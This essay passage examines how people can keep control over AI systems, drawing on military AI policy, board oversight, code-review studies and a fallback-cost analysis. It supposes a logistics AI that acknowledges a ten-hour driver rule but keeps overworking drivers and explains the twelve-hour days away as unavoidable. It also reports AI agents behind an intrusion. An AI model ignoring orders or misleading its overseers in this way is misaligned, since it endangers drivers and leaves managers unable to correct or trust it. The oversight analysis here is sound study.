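US policy does not specify when a person must exercise judgment over an autonomous weapon. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do this by choosing where, when and against what to use a weapon. The directive does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" or require a person to approve every shot, so it can accommodate automatic missile defenses such as the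 Phalanx. This flexibility is sensible, but the word "appropriate" makes a violation hard to prove.

The American and Chinese governments have been vaguer still. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) In the same interview he said the agreement covered only "major" military operations. A ship's gun that fires automatically at a missile would break the broader rule but probably not the narrower one.

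Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military agreement. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026), but that phrase commits neither army to anything specific. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The two governments had put some things in writing after an earlier summit in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but nothing about human control.

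Even a written promise that a human will be "involved" would fall well short of tracking and tracing, because an officer who approved a list of 1,000 targets without time to read it would count as involved.

### Why shareholders can dismiss managers

Companies have long separated control from operations. Most of a car maker's shareholders could not build a car, but they elect directors who can dismiss the managers. This power is real only if shareholders can find out how the managers are doing, someone else could do the managers' job, and the company would survive the change.

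Shareholders use independent accounts to judge when to act. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, it hid debts in off-the-books partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Enron's shareholders could still vote, but they saw little reason in the accounts to do so.

A board also needs a company that can carry on without the person it dismisses. OpenAI's board answered to a nonprofit's mission instead of to shareholders, but it had clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which could have left the board with hardly any company to run. Altman returned within five days.

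There are a few independent accounts of what AI systems do. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, according to Perez. Those evaluators would examine how companies develop AI, so they would not audit the AI at a logistics firm. The firm could get independent evidence from customers' complaints, drivers' time sheets and trackers in the trucks, as long as the AI could not edit those records.

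Owners can be slow to learn what their AI systems are doing. According to Perez, after Hugging Face stopped an intrusion in July 2026, OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents.

Rival AI systems to manage the logistics firm are easier to find because several companies sell capable models, although a replacement may have the same fault as the original. It is less certain that the firm would survive the change, because it would need to have kept its orders, contracts and delivery records in a format that another system can read.

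The analogy also makes AI look too trustworthy in one respect. A manager who cheats shareholders may go to prison or never find another job, but an AI system may have no comparable reason to behave. People therefore have to rely more on the threat of replacing the system, or train it to behave well without that threat.

### How much people can actually oversee

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. People often accept an algorithm's bad advice, and they often make things worse when they overrule it. The policies can then reassure the public about a flawed algorithm and shift the blame to the staff using it.

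Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then to open that case to public review. People would control the choice of system instead of individual decisions, which is close to the goal-setting view. But somebody still has to gather the evidence and keep it accurate as the system changes.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm gave engineers a year to use AI to double the number of code changes each of them completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusts for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the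 same months.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 proposed changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI in their main estimate, with company-wide trends accounting for much of the rest. The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Human review became both rarer and thinner:

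| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

At those rates, about 11 of every 100 changes once had no human reviewer. After the 3.1-fold growth, there were 310 changes for every earlier 100, and about 99 of them had no human reviewer, roughly nine times as many as before.

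There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have been doing a good job, but these measures are crude and would miss a security hole that nobody had found yet. The results also come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI and whose developers chose when to start using it.

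The study shows what a goal can hide. Managers asked for twice as many changes and got them, but they could not tell from the number they were watching that people had stopped reviewing almost a third of the code. He and his colleagues recommend also setting targets for the amount and depth of human review, and deciding beforehand which changes can go without it.

Public code shows a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate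 was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI cannot fully explain why it is low.

### Orders that nobody can enforce

Suppose the logistics firm's managers notice that drivers are working twelve-hour days. They repeat the ten-hour rule, and the AI acknowledges it but carries on as before. If the firm cannot run without the AI, the managers cannot enforce the rule. The main objection to relying on control of goals is that people can enforce an order only if they can detect a refusal and respond by withdrawing the system.

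For a system that weighs the consequences of disobeying, the threat works only if:

*chance of detection × chance of withdrawal × loss from withdrawal > gain from refusing*

If managers detected 90% of an AI's refusals but withdrew the AI after only 1% of those, each refusal would carry a 0.9% chance of withdrawal. Perfect monitoring would raise that only to 1%. To raise it further, managers would have to be more likely to withdraw the AI when they detect a refusal, which requires having another way to do the work.

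Many systems follow human direction without a threat. Ordinary route-planning software follows a new rule once an engineer has programmed it correctly, and a well-trained AI may accept correction without weighing what would happen if it refused. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that, on the tracking view, people can control a system simply because it is reliably aligned with their reasons. But if that alignment fails, they still need a way to do without the system while someone repairs it.

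*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that theories of meaningful human control treat people's ability to take over as always available, when it fades without use. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but an emergency may not give them enough time. Margondai and colleagues also predict that people may eventually prefer to depend on AI, which would make them less likely to take work back from it even where they could. The paper is theoretical and offers no new data to test these claims.

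### How much fallback is enough

Defenders of goal control can reply that the fallback could be another AI system, or a small core of the service that people run until a replacement is ready, instead of a full manual service.

Suppose each of the logistics firm's 50 office staff can plan 100 deliveries a day with ordinary software. Together they can plan 5,000, which is enough for the 4,000 medical deliveries. A second supplier's AI could take over the rest after a week. If each missed delivery costs the firm $2, the change would cost:

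195,000 × 7 × $2 = about $2.7 million

The managers can therefore believably threaten to switch systems, but only over something serious. If the AI's refusal costs the firm $50,000 a week, switching would take more than a year to pay for itself, and the managers would probably put up with the refusal. If they kept the second system connected and could switch in a day, switching would cost $390,000 and pay for itself in about eight weeks, so they could also enforce less important orders.

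This arithmetic includes only the firm's own losses. Tired drivers endanger themselves and everyone else on the road, and the firm might save money by letting the AI overwork them. A regulator would then have to make the firm switch, which would be much easier if hospitals kept getting their supplies in the meantime.

The reply works well when the problem is in one system and an independent replacement is available. If people stopped trusting advanced AI altogether, however, the logistics firm would still have its trucks and drivers but could make only 5,000 deliveries a day, or 2.5% of its normal volume, until it hired more planners. It would need 2,000 planners for full service, though better ordinary software might reduce that number.

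So people can control an AI system without being able to do all of its work, but authority over its goals is not enough. They also need a fallback, with enough people or independent machines to keep the most important work going until they have a replacement they trust. Some of those people have to know the work well enough to recognize a bad result. If none of the 50 office staff had ever planned a route, they might accept the AI's explanation that twelve-hour days were unavoidable.
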